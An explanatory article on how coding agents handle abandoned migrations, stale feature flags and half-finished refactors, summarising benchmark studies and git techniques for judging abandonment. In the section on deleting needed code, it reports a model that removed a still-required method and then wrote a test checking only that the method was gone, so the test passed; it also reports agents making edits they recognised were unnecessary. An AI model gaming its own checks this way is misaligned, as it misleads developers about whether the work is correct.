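# Coding agents completing abandoned experiments and dead refactors

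## What counts as abandoned work, and the agent's choice

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run a software project's code over many steps. Developers often use these agents on projects that are years old. Such projects contain unfinished work, such as a half-replaced library, a switch for a feature that never launched, or experimental code that never became part of the main program. Developers still plan to finish some of this work but have abandoned other parts. An agent that mistakes abandoned work for the project's current direction may complete it, producing a competent change that the developer doesn't want. No known study measures how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from research on obsolete code, old feature flags and agents' imitation of existing code, and from engineers' accounts of stalled projects.

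### Basic terms

The model acts on files through a harness, a program that supplies tools, executes the model's commands and returns the results. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also counts permission checks and memory loading among the harness's jobs. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly separates the model, a loop that calls it repeatedly, and a scaffold that manages context, tools and state. At the start of a session, the harness usually loads an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, containing the developer's conventions and standing rules.

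A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. Most projects keep this history with a program called Git, whose glossary defines a commit as a stored snapshot of the project and a branch as a line of development. Merging a branch brings its contents into another branch. On the hosting site GitHub, developers normally merge through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others accept or reject.

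Fowler's book on refactoring defines a refactor as a change to the internal structure of software that is meant to make it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. A migration replaces one technology or pattern with another across a codebase, often one file or one team at a time, and may also change behaviour. The essay *Migrations*, which draws on a large migration at Uber, divides the work into three phases: derisking, or trying the new approach on the hardest cases; enabling, or building tools to convert the easy ninety percent; and finishing, when the last users leave the old system. If work stops before the last phase is complete, the old and new patterns both stay in the code.

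A feature flag is a switch that selects between code paths while a program runs. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, follows an imaginary team rewriting an algorithm in a simulation game. The team adds an if statement that runs either the old function or a new one, which at first contains only a comment. The if statement hardly changes as the team later turns the new path on for its own staff, then for 1% of players, then for everybody.

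### Where unfinished work turns up

In a half-migrated module, some code follows a new pattern and the rest still follows the old one. Sutton (2021), in *Why finish the migration?*, describes several migrations at work that lost momentum because of reorganisations, changed priorities or fading interest. Beck, in *Delay Versus Friction*, relays Matt Basta's economic explanation that the last part of a migration is the hardest, most of the benefit already seems to have arrived, and other work looks like better value. After enough unfinished migrations, a codebase uses different technologies to solve the same problem in different places, as Hadlow (2014) describes in *the lava layer anti pattern*.

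A stale flag is a feature flag that is still in the code after its rollout or experiment has ended. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, counted 1,659 stale flags among the more than 56,000 flags at the delivery company DoorDash. Engineers there create about 2,300 flags a month, and the company estimates that removing one by hand takes one to two hours.

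Experimental branches accumulate less noticeably. A developer opens a branch to try something, makes some commits and moves on. Git keeps the branch until somebody deletes it, even if nobody wants it anymore.

Agents also often write plan files for themselves, listing the steps they intend to take. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes such a plan as a design document for a reader who has only the current files and the plan, with no memory of earlier plans. The plan is useful during the task, but the file stays unchanged afterwards, even if the developer has changed course. In *Agent stuck referencing stale, completed plans*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, Garimella (2026) reported that in long sessions the agent kept returning to old plans and ignored the latest request. A Cursor employee attributed this to the automatic summarising of long conversations,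 which could carry over a "still need to do" item from an earlier task. When another user typed only "continue" in an unrelated chat, the agent offered to resume a plan file that was open or recently viewed. Most of the plans in the original report were complete rather than abandoned, but an agent could return to an abandoned plan in the same way.

### Abandoned, paused and finished

Abandoned work is unfinished work that the developer has decided, openly or tacitly, not to continue. Paused work is also unfinished, but the developer still means to complete it. Finished work has reached the state its developer wanted, even if traces of the old state remain. Abandoned and paused work differ in the developer's intention, which isn't in the repository unless somebody wrote it down.

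The function containing Hodgson's if statement might read the same in four different situations. The team could be halfway through the rollout. It could have switched every player to the new algorithm a year ago and never deleted the old one. The new algorithm could have failed its trial. Or the split could be permanent. Hodgson notes that flags reserving features for paying customers can last for years, and that operators keep a few emergency switches almost indefinitely. A label such as "stale" may not help much either. DoorDash applies it when nobody has modified a flag for 90 days and the code still refers to it, unless someone has retired or exempted the flag. A launched feature and a dropped one can both meet those conditions.

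Being on the main branch doesn't prove that code is current either. GitHub's *proposing changes to your work with pull requests* describes pull requests as a way to ensure that the default branch holds only finished and approved work. But teams that use release flags deliberately ship incomplete, untested code to production behind a switch, and, as Hodgson points out, they may never turn it on.

Code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap in experiments with pairs of implementations that pass the same tests. In one pair, the first version returns an error and the second raises an exception. Since both versions work, a passing test cannot show which one the team wants next time. In long-lived projects, colleagues often know the reasons, and Software Mansion's *First steps in mature projects* observes that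 people learn them by asking on Slack, which agents cannot yet do.

The commit history holds some information that the files lack. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well agents delete obsolete code, meaning code that the current version of a program no longer needs. The researchers withheld each project's history by replacing it with a single commit, and they gave all its files the same modification time so that dates would not hint at which files they had altered. An agent in a real repository can usually read the history.

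Even with the history, it can be hard to tell paused work from abandoned work, sometimes for the developers themselves. The software company Gusto was in the sixth year of moving from Backbone to React, two JavaScript frameworks, when Sutton wrote about it. Another of its migrations took four years. Both would have looked abandoned if judged by age alone. But when developers simply lose interest in work, there may be no date on which they abandoned it, because nobody decided to stop.

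### Two opposite errors

An agent can complete work that the developer has abandoned. It can also mistake paused work for abandoned work, and then delete it or write code that conflicts with it.

When an agent completes dropped work, a developer has to review it, which often takes a long time because finishing a migration touches many files. If the change passes review, the team has to maintain more code in a pattern it had decided against, and the pattern's problems now affect more places. Later agents, which tend to follow the code nearest their task, also have more examples of the pattern to copy. Human teams face a similar problem. *Migrations* warns that teams who join a migration are betting on its completion, and have to undo their own work if the organisers give up. One of the failures that Yuan and colleagues examined shows a model extending unwanted code on a small scale. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash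 kept an obsolete method that the correct solution deletes, and wrote a new supporting method for it.

With flags, the damage can reach customers. Chandratre and Datar warn that the default value in the code may differ from the value in production, so a tool that reads only the source can silently make the wrong path permanent. They also describe a trading firm that repurposed a stale flag during a deployment and set off $460 million of unintended trades within 45 minutes. That accident did not come from an agent finishing old work, but it shows the harm that reactivating dormant code can cause.

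The opposite error is clearest when an agent deletes work the developer meant to resume. If the work was committed, the developer can recover it from Git, but only after noticing the loss and finding the right commit. Uncommitted work is less safe. Claude Code saves files before each edit so that the developer can rewind, but according to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding reverses changes made by shell commands only in files that Claude had already changed with its editing tools in the same conversation.

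Agents sometimes delete code that is still needed. Yuan and colleagues took code that developers had once removed from 34 Python projects, put it back into current versions so that tests failed, and asked agents to remove it again. Across 200 tasks and seven models, 115 of the 1,400 runs broke at least one test file that had passed before, and every model did so at least once. In one run, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone, and the test passed. All of these tasks involve obsolete code, so they bear on whether an agent can tell needed code from unneeded code. They don't test whether it can tell paused work from abandoned work.

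An agent can also make this error without deleting anything. According to *Migrations*, the first step in finishing a live migration is to make sure all new code uses the new approach. An agent that believes the migration is dead will write new code in the old style. Each addition is small and passes its tests, but somebody has to convert it later.

### An invented example

Suppose an online shop has an orders module with 12 handlers, each a function that deals with one kind of request.

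Eight of the handlers report failure by raising an exception, which interrupts the function and passes the error up to the code that called it. The other four use a newer "Result" style, in which the function returns an object containing either a value or an error, and the caller checks which. A developer last extended the Result style 14 months ago, and two of the exception-raising handlers are newer than that.

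The four Result handlers still have their old exception-raising code beside the new, and a flag called `use_result_api` chooses between the two. The flag defaults to true in the code but is at 0% in production, so no customer's request reaches the Result code. There is also an unmerged branch called `result-everywhere`.

The developer now gives a coding agent this request: "add a refund handler and tidy up this module".

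An agent that opened only the module's files would have some reason to think the Result style is meant to replace the older one, because it is newer and its flag defaults to on. The production setting and the two later handlers are evidence against this. The request doesn't settle the question, since "tidy up" could mean converting everything to Result, removing Result, or fixing some variable names.

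### The agent's options

Sutton says a human team with a half-done migration can finish it, roll it back, or live with it. An agent can also ask which to do, and it has more reason to ask than the team does because the decision belongs to someone else.

To finish the migration, the agent would convert the eight exception-raising handlers, write the refund handler in the Result style and perhaps merge anything useful from `result-everywhere`. If the migration is paused and the developer wants it done now, this is a generous reading of "tidy up". If it was dropped, the developer gets eight rewritten handlers and a refund feature built on the wrong pattern.

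Leaving the migration unfinished means adding the refund handler without letting any cleanup touch the split between the two styles. This is the smallest change, but the agent still has to guess which style the new handler should use to report errors. The module also keeps the problems that Sutton attributes to unfinished migrations, including security holes, slower software and newcomers who learn a pattern and then discover it is one half of a migration.

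Removal would delete the Result code, the flag and its checks, so that every handler raises exceptions. Hadlow's argument that consistent old technology is sometimes better than a fragmented codebase gives this option some support. But removal destroys work in progress if the developer was only waiting for a free month to finish it.

Asking interrupts the user and only works if someone is there to answer. OpenAI's plan template instructs an agent carrying out a plan not to prompt the user for "next steps", and Claude Code has a non-interactive mode that runs a single prompt and exits. In either case, the agent may have to put its question in the pull request, after it has already written the code.

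## How agents treat old and half-replaced code by default

Without instructions, an agent that adds code to a half-migrated module usually follows whichever style, old or new, the files closest to its task use. An agent that repairs a program also tends to leave obsolete code in place, even where a developer's own repair would delete it. The evidence comes from experiments that controlled what a repository contained and from comparisons of agents' changes with those of human developers.

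### Copying the nearest code

Zhu and colleagues built a small web application for managing tasks and projects. It has six endpoints, functions that each answer one kind of web request, and each is in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. In every trial, an agent had to add a seventh endpoint that returns a single task.

The researchers picked six details that a programmer could write in either of two ways: whether the endpoint sends a task's identifier as a number or a string, whether the code returns an error or raises an exception, how field names are spelled, how true-or-false fields are named, whether the response has an outer wrapper, and whether the code uses a chain of if statements or a lookup table. Hidden tests accepted both versions of each detail.

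The researchers tested four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex CLI. They ran each combination of agent, detail and condition 15 times, always in a fresh copy of the repository, for 5,625 trials in all.

They first removed all six endpoints to see what the agents would write with nothing to imitate. The agents chose the same version of each detail in 359 of 360 trials. They favoured the most direct version, such as an unconverted identifier or an error returned immediately. The researchers then restored the endpoints, all written in the version the agents had not chosen. The agents now followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 trials. Their preferences in an empty repository therefore predicted poorly what they would do in an established one.

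The main experiment mixed the two versions. The researchers called the task files "local", because the new endpoint belonged with them, and the project files "siblings". They started with a repository that used one version throughout, then rewrote one, two or three files in one group to use the alternative and left the other group alone. When no file in either group used the alternative, no agent adopted it. Adoption rose to 21% with one task file rewritten, 49% with two, and 96% with all three.

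The project files had little influence on their own. In 1,079 trials where only project files used the alternative, agents adopted it 13 times (1.2%). In 45 of Sonnet's trials on identifiers, it always had the project files in its context and still followed the task files every time. It explicitly discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of those trials, so it had not simply missed the project files.

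The project files did matter when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet added the outer wrapper in 8 of 15 trials when only the task files used it, and in all 15 when the project files used it too. For Opus the count rose from 9 to 15.

Results differ greatly between the six details, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table combines the four agents' results and shows in how many of 60 trials the agents adopted the alternative, unless the cell gives another total.

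| Alternative version | One task file uses it | Two task files | All three task files | All three project files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifier as a string | 13 of 59 | 49 | 60 | 0 |
| Field names in camelCase | 7 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Outer wrapper on the response | 0 | 4 | 47 | 0 |
| `is_` prefix on true-or-false fields | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| Exception raised for an error | 27 | 42 | 60 | 6 |
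| Lookup table | 27 | 43 | 60 | 7 |

A single file was enough to make agents raise exceptions in nearly half the trials, but they almost never used the `is_` prefix until every task file had it. Agents already preferred the lookup table, which may be why one example had such an effect there.

It also mattered which file contained the example. Sonnet sent the identifier as a string in 1 of 15 trials when the example was in the file that creates tasks, 3 when it was in the file that updates them, and 10 when it was in the file that lists them. Sonnet adopted camelCase field names in 11 of 15 trials with one example in the list file, but in none with two examples, one in the create file and one in the update file. With gpt-6-sol, moving two string-identifier examples between files changed adoption from 0 of 15 trials to 15 of 15. Only Opus showed no clear effect from the location of the examples.

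Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list file had so much influence. The agents may have copied the file most similar in purpose, since the list endpoint and the new endpoint both read tasks without changing them, but the experiment did not test this. The results show that a reviewer cannot predict what an agent will copy just by counting how often each pattern occurs.

### Existing code in real projects

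The copying in the main experiment is less surprising because the prompt told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. To see whether the effect held more widely, the researchers used four open-source web projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote existing handlers in one style or another and asked agents to write a new one, this time with no guidance about style.

The agents wrote new error handlers in the same style as the local code in all 945 trials that passed the tests and had a classifiable result, out of 960 trials run. Changing the sibling code had no effect.

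Agents copied the response wrapper less consistently. None of the 207 working implementations added it when local handlers lacked it, while 148 of 210 did when local handlers had it. The rate varied by agent and project. In the Go project, Sonnet never adopted the wrapper in 30 trials, while gpt-6-sol adopted it in all 30. Local code therefore strongly influenced agents even without an instruction to follow it, but they did not always copy it.

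*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) uses a similar design to study security, comparing agents' work in versions of a repository that differ only in whether the related code is secure. It also cites earlier work by Lyu and colleagues on automatic edit suggestions, in which insecure patterns from the programmer's editor, including the edit history, could carry over into the suggested code. Agents' tendency to copy existing code can therefore spread security flaws as well as naming conventions.

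### What the copying means for dropped work

An experiment confined to one module resembles the condition in which all three task files used the alternative and the project files did not. In that condition, agents extended the local pattern in 347 of 360 trials. Suppose the online shop's developer had converted every handler in the orders module to the Result style, disliked it, and kept exceptions everywhere else. The rest of the repository would be the best evidence of the developer's preference, but it would probably have little effect on an agent adding a refund handler to that module.

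A stalled migration is more like the conditions with one or two converted task files. In the original version of the invented example, four of the 12 handlers, or one third, have Result code. Agents adopted the alternative in 21% of trials at that level, but the rate ranged from zero to 45% depending on the detail, so the average is a poor guide to any particular migration. If one of the four Result handlers did something close to a refund, such as cancelling an order, the agent might be more likely to copy it.

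These comparisons have limits. Zhu and colleagues did not mark any pattern as abandoned or vary its age. The agents only had to add one endpoint, so the experiment measured whether they would extend a pattern into new code, not whether they would convert old files or merge a forgotten branch. The task files were also closer to the new code and more relevant to it than the project files, so the design cannot separate the effects of proximity and relevance.

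In most modules, the developer wants the agent to copy local code. Copying becomes a problem when the developer has rejected the local pattern and the agent has no information about that decision. Agents in these trials almost always followed an explicit written rule over the existing code, so they can depart from local patterns.

### Leaving obsolete code in place

Yuan and colleagues studied what agents remove. They built 200 cleanup tasks by putting deleted code back into projects. To find that code, they compared a project's current version with one from up to 750 commits earlier and looked for code that developers had deleted without replacing it.

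One of their examples comes from Jedi, a library for analysing and autocompleting Python code. When Jedi stopped supporting Python 2, its developers removed a function that corrected how that version stored attribute names, along with two lines that called it when saving an object. The researchers' software can restore both pieces. The restored code looks purposeful, but Jedi no longer needs it. On average, a task contained 257 lines of such code across about 16 files.

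The evaluation used three measures. A task counted as resolved if every test file passed at the end. Recovery was the share of initially failing test files that the agent repaired, or zero if it broke any test file that had passed before. Deletion coverage was the share of the restored lines that the agent removed, calculated as |G ∩ D| / |G|, where G is the set of non-blank lines that the correct solution deletes and D is the set that the agent deletes.

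The best model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 23% of the tasks and removed an average of 76.2% of the obsolete lines. The weakest resolved 1%. Agents deleted nothing in only 2.1% of the 1,201 unresolved runs. In 12.4% of them, the agent removed at least nine tenths of the obsolete lines but still failed.

In that experiment, the researchers explicitly told the agents to remove old code. They then gave three of the models a more ordinary request on 40 of the tasks. They said the repository was not working correctly and asked the models to repair it, without mentioning obsolete code.

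| Model | Coverage with cleanup request | Coverage with repair request | Recovery with cleanup request | Recovery with repair request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Deletion coverage fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, but recovery changed much less. Agents could often repair the failing tests while leaving most of the old code in place, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the agent has cleaned up the surrounding code.

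The repair prompt also told agents to "avoid unrelated edits", which gave them a reason to leave harmless old code in place. Because the experiment removed a hint about obsolete code and discouraged broad changes at the same time, it cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

### The Jedi case

In another Jedi task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and extended it with a new method for restoring that state.

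The developers had removed the save method, and the current version didn't need a matching method to restore the saved state. Adding one would make sense if the save method belonged in the program, since saving an object's state is of little use unless something can restore it. Here, the agent's addition made the obsolete code look more deliberate and left more of it for somebody to remove.

In this run, the cleanup prompt warned the agent that remnants of an older version were present, but the agent treated this method as something to support. That makes the case the closest documented parallel to an agent completing an abandoned refactor. However, it is only one run, and we can only infer from the agent's edits that it interpreted the method as a half-finished feature.

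The agent also could not look up the commit that originally deleted the save method, because Yuan and colleagues had withheld the Git history, which an agent would normally have. An agent that has the full history and checks it might do better than the benchmark's 23% suggests.

The benchmark's obsolete code breaks tests, which gives the agent something to investigate. Abandoned work may not provide that clue, since an unused experiment behind a switched-off flag can sit in a repository for years without breaking anything. Obsolete code has also usually worked in an earlier version, whereas an abandoned refactor may never have worked. The results therefore help show how agents handle unwanted code, but they do not give a failure rate for abandoned work.

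### Adding a condition instead of deleting

Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, examined a similar habit in ordinary bug fixes. They call it deletion avoidance, the tendency to keep code that the intended change requires removing. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, each with the developer's own fix.

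The researchers compared fixes from five models with those of the developers. They focused on 197 tasks that involved deletion and that all five models had solved, meaning their fixes passed the tests. On the average task, the models removed only between 65% and 72% of the lines that the developer had removed.

Poor searching explains part of the gap. When every deleted line is weighted equally, the models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines and the correct function, class or module section for 68% to 74%, but deleted the exact line for only 45% to 52%. The final drop of 21 to 28 percentage points comes from lines the models failed to delete even though they had edited the right part of the code.

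Models often added a condition that bypassed the old logic. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this "Guard-and-Go" and found it in 29% of the passing fixes they classified. In its most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old logic still handles everything else. A language model assigned these labels, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the finer categories by hand.

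This habit can leave a function with a new path, an old path and a condition between them, which looks much like Hodgson's feature flag or a stalled migration. Someone who opens the file a year later may not know whether the old path is a deliberate fallback or a leftover. An agent fixing a bug could therefore create a half-replaced module that another agent later tries to complete.

A bug can have several good solutions, so a model's fix is not necessarily wrong because it differs from the developer's. The researchers addressed part of this problem by adding tests to 34 tasks in which deletion made up a large part of the developer's fix. The new tests failed if a chosen piece of old code was still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made a total of 136 attempts. Of these, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% passed both the original and new tests.

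A third of the apparently successful fixes had therefore kept code that the developer removed. The stricter tests require its removal as part of the job, though a different solution could behave correctly with the code in place. But when a developer does want the old code gone, ordinary tests of behaviour will often not detect that it is still there.

### Three possible explanations

The results suggest that an agent might preserve or extend unwanted work because it copies nearby code, tends not to delete code, or doesn't recognize that code is obsolete. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same change.

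#### Copying what is near

For new code, copying has the strongest experimental support. Zhu and colleagues kept the task and its tests constant and changed only the surrounding files, and the agents' choices changed with them. Agents can copy even after noticing the alternative, as Sonnet's discussions of the conflicting identifiers show.

In the orders module, copying could explain why an agent writes the refund handler in the Result style. It explains less well why an agent would convert the eight exception-raising handlers, because those handlers are local examples of the other style. It also doesn't explain Guard-and-Go, in which the agent keeps the old logic and adds a condition.

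#### Reluctance to delete

Reluctance is harder to establish because an agent may leave code in place for many reasons. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to isolate deletion with CanItDelete, their benchmark of 200 tasks taken from real commits. Each task supplies one complete file and a request to delete something from it, and the correct answer adds no code. The researchers chose difficult examples, with deletions in at least three separate places.

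Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 79% of the tasks correctly, and the weakest of the 12 models completed 18%. In about 70% of the failures across all models, the model left behind some of the code it was supposed to delete. The models had trouble deleting code even when the user had clearly asked them to.

Five of the models then received progressively more help. An explicit instruction to delete the code without a workaround raised or lowered success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. Pointing to the relevant region added at most seven points, and supplying the exact lines added 6.5 to 31.5 points.

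If the models had simply been unwilling to delete, the explicit instruction should have helped more. Its small effect suggests that they mainly struggled to tell exactly where to start and stop. Even when given the exact lines, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. "Reluctance" is therefore a loose description, and Ebrahimi and colleagues use "deletion avoidance" only for the visible result, not for a motive.

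Training may contribute to the problem. In a pilot study, the researchers added 12,821 deletion examples to a small model's training data, making up about 0.7% of it. The share of CanItDelete tasks in which the model left behind code it was supposed to delete fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, and its success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.7%.

However, the model also became more likely to delete too much, by 6.2 percentage points, which would be harmful in a repository with paused work. The pilot involved one model, so it is only early evidence that more practice at deletion would help. CanItDelete also gives the agent a request in which someone has already decided what to remove. With abandoned work, the agent first has to find out whether the developer wants it removed.

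#### Failure to see that code is obsolete

Some unwanted code is easy to identify. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) asked agents to edit artificial programs in several ways, including removing functions that the programs never called. Agents often did these tasks almost perfectly, even in large programs, because they could trace the calls with search tools and short scripts.

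Agents had more trouble with a task that involved comparing two classes. The classes performed mostly the same calculations, but the researchers had renamed variables, reordered lines and split up some of the steps. The agents had to move the shared logic to one place and leave only the real differences in the original classes. Accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200.

The agents preserved the program's behaviour in more than 90% of cases. Their usual mistake was to leave too much code in the separate classes, treating equivalent lines as different. Keeping the original variable names helped more than removing any other kind of disguise, which suggests the agents relied heavily on names.

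A half-migrated module poses a similar difficulty. Its old and new paths may do the same job under different names and in a different order. Searching for uncalled functions will not help if the code still refers to both paths. In the orders module, for example, the code refers to the Result path through `use_result_api`, though no customer request reaches it. Even an agent that recognizes that the two paths are equivalent does not know which one the developer wants to keep.

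The cleanup benchmark gives this explanation some further support. When Yuan and colleagues told models which files contained obsolete code, GPT-6.1 Sol's deletion coverage rose from 69.5% to 84.6%, and its resolution rate rose from 15% to 27.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also deleted more of the right code but resolved slightly fewer tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B deleted slightly less. Knowing where to look helped some models, but they still had to distinguish obsolete code from the current code beside it.

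### Changing code when no change is needed

Recognising the situation may not be enough either. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fixes. The agents only had to notice that each bug was gone and leave the code alone. They could also read the Git history, where the latest commit contained the fix. The five models, run in four harnesses built by the models' makers, still made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

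The researchers tried two further prompts that told the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The second also told it to report the result and change nothing if the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug had already been fixed in 79.5% of runs with the first prompt and 81% with the second, but it left the code alone in 65.5% of runs with the first and 80.5% with the second.

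In some runs, the agent recognised that the bug was gone but still made an unnecessary edit. Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suggest that it comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. An agent asked to "tidy up" the orders module could show the same bias. It might correctly conclude that the Result migration is dead and still rewrite part of it, because the request seems to call for a visible change.

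The same study provides evidence against a general drive to finish things. In another 150 tasks, a weaker model had left a faulty or incomplete fix in the repository, and the agent needed to do more work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that allowed agents to make no change, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

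These were relatively hard bugs, since the weaker model had already failed to fix them. Still, the result shows that agents can mistake unfinished work for finished work, as well as build on code that nobody wants. One possible reason for the difference, which no experiment has tested directly, is how complete the code looks. A plausible but faulty fix may look finished, while a save method with no restore method looks incomplete.

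### Separating the explanations in practice

Someone who builds or instructs an agent can partly separate these causes by running the same task with and without one extra fact. For the orders module, they could add that the developer has dropped the Result style. They could run each version of the request several times, starting from a fresh copy of the repository each time.

If the agent extends the Result style only when the statement is absent, the main problem was probably missing information. This test would not show whether the agent copied the local pattern or mistook the migration for current work. Varying which handlers use the Result style would help, since a change in the agent's choice would suggest copying.

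If the agent writes the refund handler with exceptions but leaves the Result code in place, the outcome is harder to interpret, because "tidy up" does not clearly authorise removal. The builder would need further runs that explicitly ask the agent to delete the Result code. An agent that then adds another condition around it, or removes only part of it, has trouble deleting code. Repeated runs are necessary because the same agent often made different choices in identical copies of a repository.

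## Reading code and commit history for signs of abandonment

The current files of a half-migrated module show how far the migration got, but the commit history is usually better evidence of whether developers still mean to finish, because it shows what they did next. An agent can inspect both with ordinary Git commands. It should look for cues that the developers abandoned the work or still plan to finish it. No single cue is conclusive, because each can have more than one cause.

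### Seven cues

The table lists the cues in the order an agent should check them. The first three need only the commit history and take a minute or two. The last may require access to an issue tracker. The entries are rules of thumb rather than measured rates.

| Cue | If the migration is live | If it is paused | If it is abandoned | What can imitate the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last change that advanced the migration | Days or weeks ago | Months ago, after steady progress | Months or years ago, often after progress slowed | Finished code is also quiet; bulk reformatting gives old code a new date |
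| Pattern in newer code | New pattern | Mixed, or no newer code exists | Old pattern | People or agents copying the nearest file |
| Reverts | The reverted step soon returns | One revert, with a stated obstacle | Several reverts that nobody restored | An emergency rollback |
| Callers and entry points | More callers over time | A steady number of callers | No callers, or callers that went back to the old code | Calls made through configuration or from another repository |
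| Tests | Tests cover both patterns and run | Skipped tests give a reason or issue number | Skipped tests give no reason, or someone deleted them | An unreliable test; a passing test of unused code |
| Comments and commit messages | Recent, and consistent with the code | A condition for resuming | A replacement, or a reason for stopping | A TODO that outlived its purpose |
| Linked issue or design note | Open, with recent discussion | Open, but waiting for something else | Closed as not planned, or replaced by another design | A tool that closes inactive issues automatically |

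### Dating the last real step

Suppose that each handler in the invented orders module has its own file in a directory called `orders/`, and that the newer code creates its return values by calling `Result(`. The agent can start with this command:

```
git log -S'Result(' --date=short --format='%h %ad %an %s' -- orders/
```

The `-S` option of `git log` finds commits that changed how many times a piece of text appears in a file. A search for `Result(` lists a commit that converts a handler, because the conversion adds calls to it, but omits one that only reindents the handler, because the count stays the same. The `-G` option would list both, because it matches any added or removed line that contains the text. *AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the origin of bugs and uses searches like these to follow code through renames and restructuring.

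The agent should then open the latest few commits with `git show`. A commit that converted another handler advanced the migration, but one that fixed a crash in an already converted handler was only maintenance, which teams often do even on code they plan to replace.

`git blame` labels each line with the commit that last changed it, so the date it shows may come from a change unrelated to the migration. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) traced 32.5 million line additions in 120 TypeScript projects and describes how easily such dates mislead. The options `-w`, `-M` and `-C` make blame ignore whitespace changes and follow lines that developers moved or copied. Even with these options, renaming one variable gives the whole line a new date.

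Bulk changes cause much of the trouble. Gurov found that 0.6% of commits, each moving at least a hundred lines, accounted for two thirds of the detected moves between files. If blame seems to date most of the orders module to a single commit, the agent should run `git show --stat` on that commit to see how much else it changed. Blame also can't date code that was never written, such as the eight missing conversions.

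Healthy code often goes unchanged too. In one of Gurov's samples, 46.3% of about two million lines had no recorded change by the end of the data, though some of those lines were recent, so the figure overstates how much code stays unchanged for good. If all 12 handlers used Result, 14 quiet months would be little evidence of abandonment, but only four do, which makes the evidence stronger.

Fourteen months without progress on a refactor to the Result style is stronger evidence of abandonment if developers were still changing the same module. The agent can check with `git log --oneline --since='14 months ago' -- orders/`. If it finds thirty commits and none of them extended the Result style, that suggests developers had chances to continue the refactor and didn't. If nobody changed the module at all, they may just have had no reason to open it.

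### Finding the direction of recent change

To see what developers chose for newer code, the agent can list the files they added:

```
git log --diff-filter=A --name-only --date=short --format='%n%h %ad %an' -- orders/
```

If several handlers share a file, `git log -L :function_name:path/to/file` shows the history of one function instead of the whole file. In the orders module, the agent would find two handlers added after the last commit that extended the Result style, and both raise exceptions.

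The two later handlers are stronger evidence than Result's more modern look. Result would look more modern whether developers had paused the move to it or given up on it. The later handlers suggest that they gave up, because their author chose exceptions when Result was already available in the same module.

Gurov's attempt to predict which lines would disappear also suggests that how code looks when new would give an agent little help in recognising what will later be removed. The models used up to 196 facts available when a developer added a line, including facts about its text, file, author and commit, to rank lines by how soon a project would remove them in bulk or along with their file. Within a project, the models ordered about 55% of the pairs they compared correctly, where guessing would give 50%. For small local revisions, they ordered 71% correctly. The experiment didn't examine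 migrations or test whether later history would have improved the predictions.

The direction of change can also mislead. Two handlers added in one commit represent one decision, so the agent should count decisions, not files. The commit's author may not have known about the migration. If another agent wrote the handlers, it may have copied the surrounding code, as agents almost always did with error handling in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Some harnesses add a co-author line to the commit message, which helps identify agent-written commits. A reviewer should treat these commits as weak evidence of what the developer wants.

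The newest code may also use neither pattern. Software Mansion notes that mature codebases can mix code from several architectural eras. If recent handlers use a third style, the developers may have replaced the migration with a different one. In that case, finishing the old one would take the module further from their plan.

### Looking for reverts

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Git's own revert command puts the word "Revert" in the message by default, so a text search finds many of them:

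```
git log -i --grep='revert' --date=short --format='%h %ad %an %s' -- orders/
```

Developers who undo a change by hand may describe it differently. The earlier `-S` search helps find these commits because removing calls to `Result(` changes the number of occurrences, just as adding them does.

Suppose the agent finds that someone converted the cancellation handler and reverted the change a week later. If the revert's commit message is "breaks the mobile app, retry after version 5", the work was paused, and the agent should find out whether version 5 has come out. If somebody reverted three conversions over two months and nobody restored them, the developers probably gave up on the approach. A single revert late on a Friday may only mean that the team needed the site working again.

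### Tracing callers and running tests

The agent should next find out whether anything uses the new code. Searching for a function's name with `git grep -n` finds its direct callers. The agent can then work backwards until it reaches an entry point, such as a web route, a scheduled job or a command that a person runs. In the orders module, the call path depends on the `use_result_api` flag, so the agent also needs the flag's rollout state, which isn't in the code.

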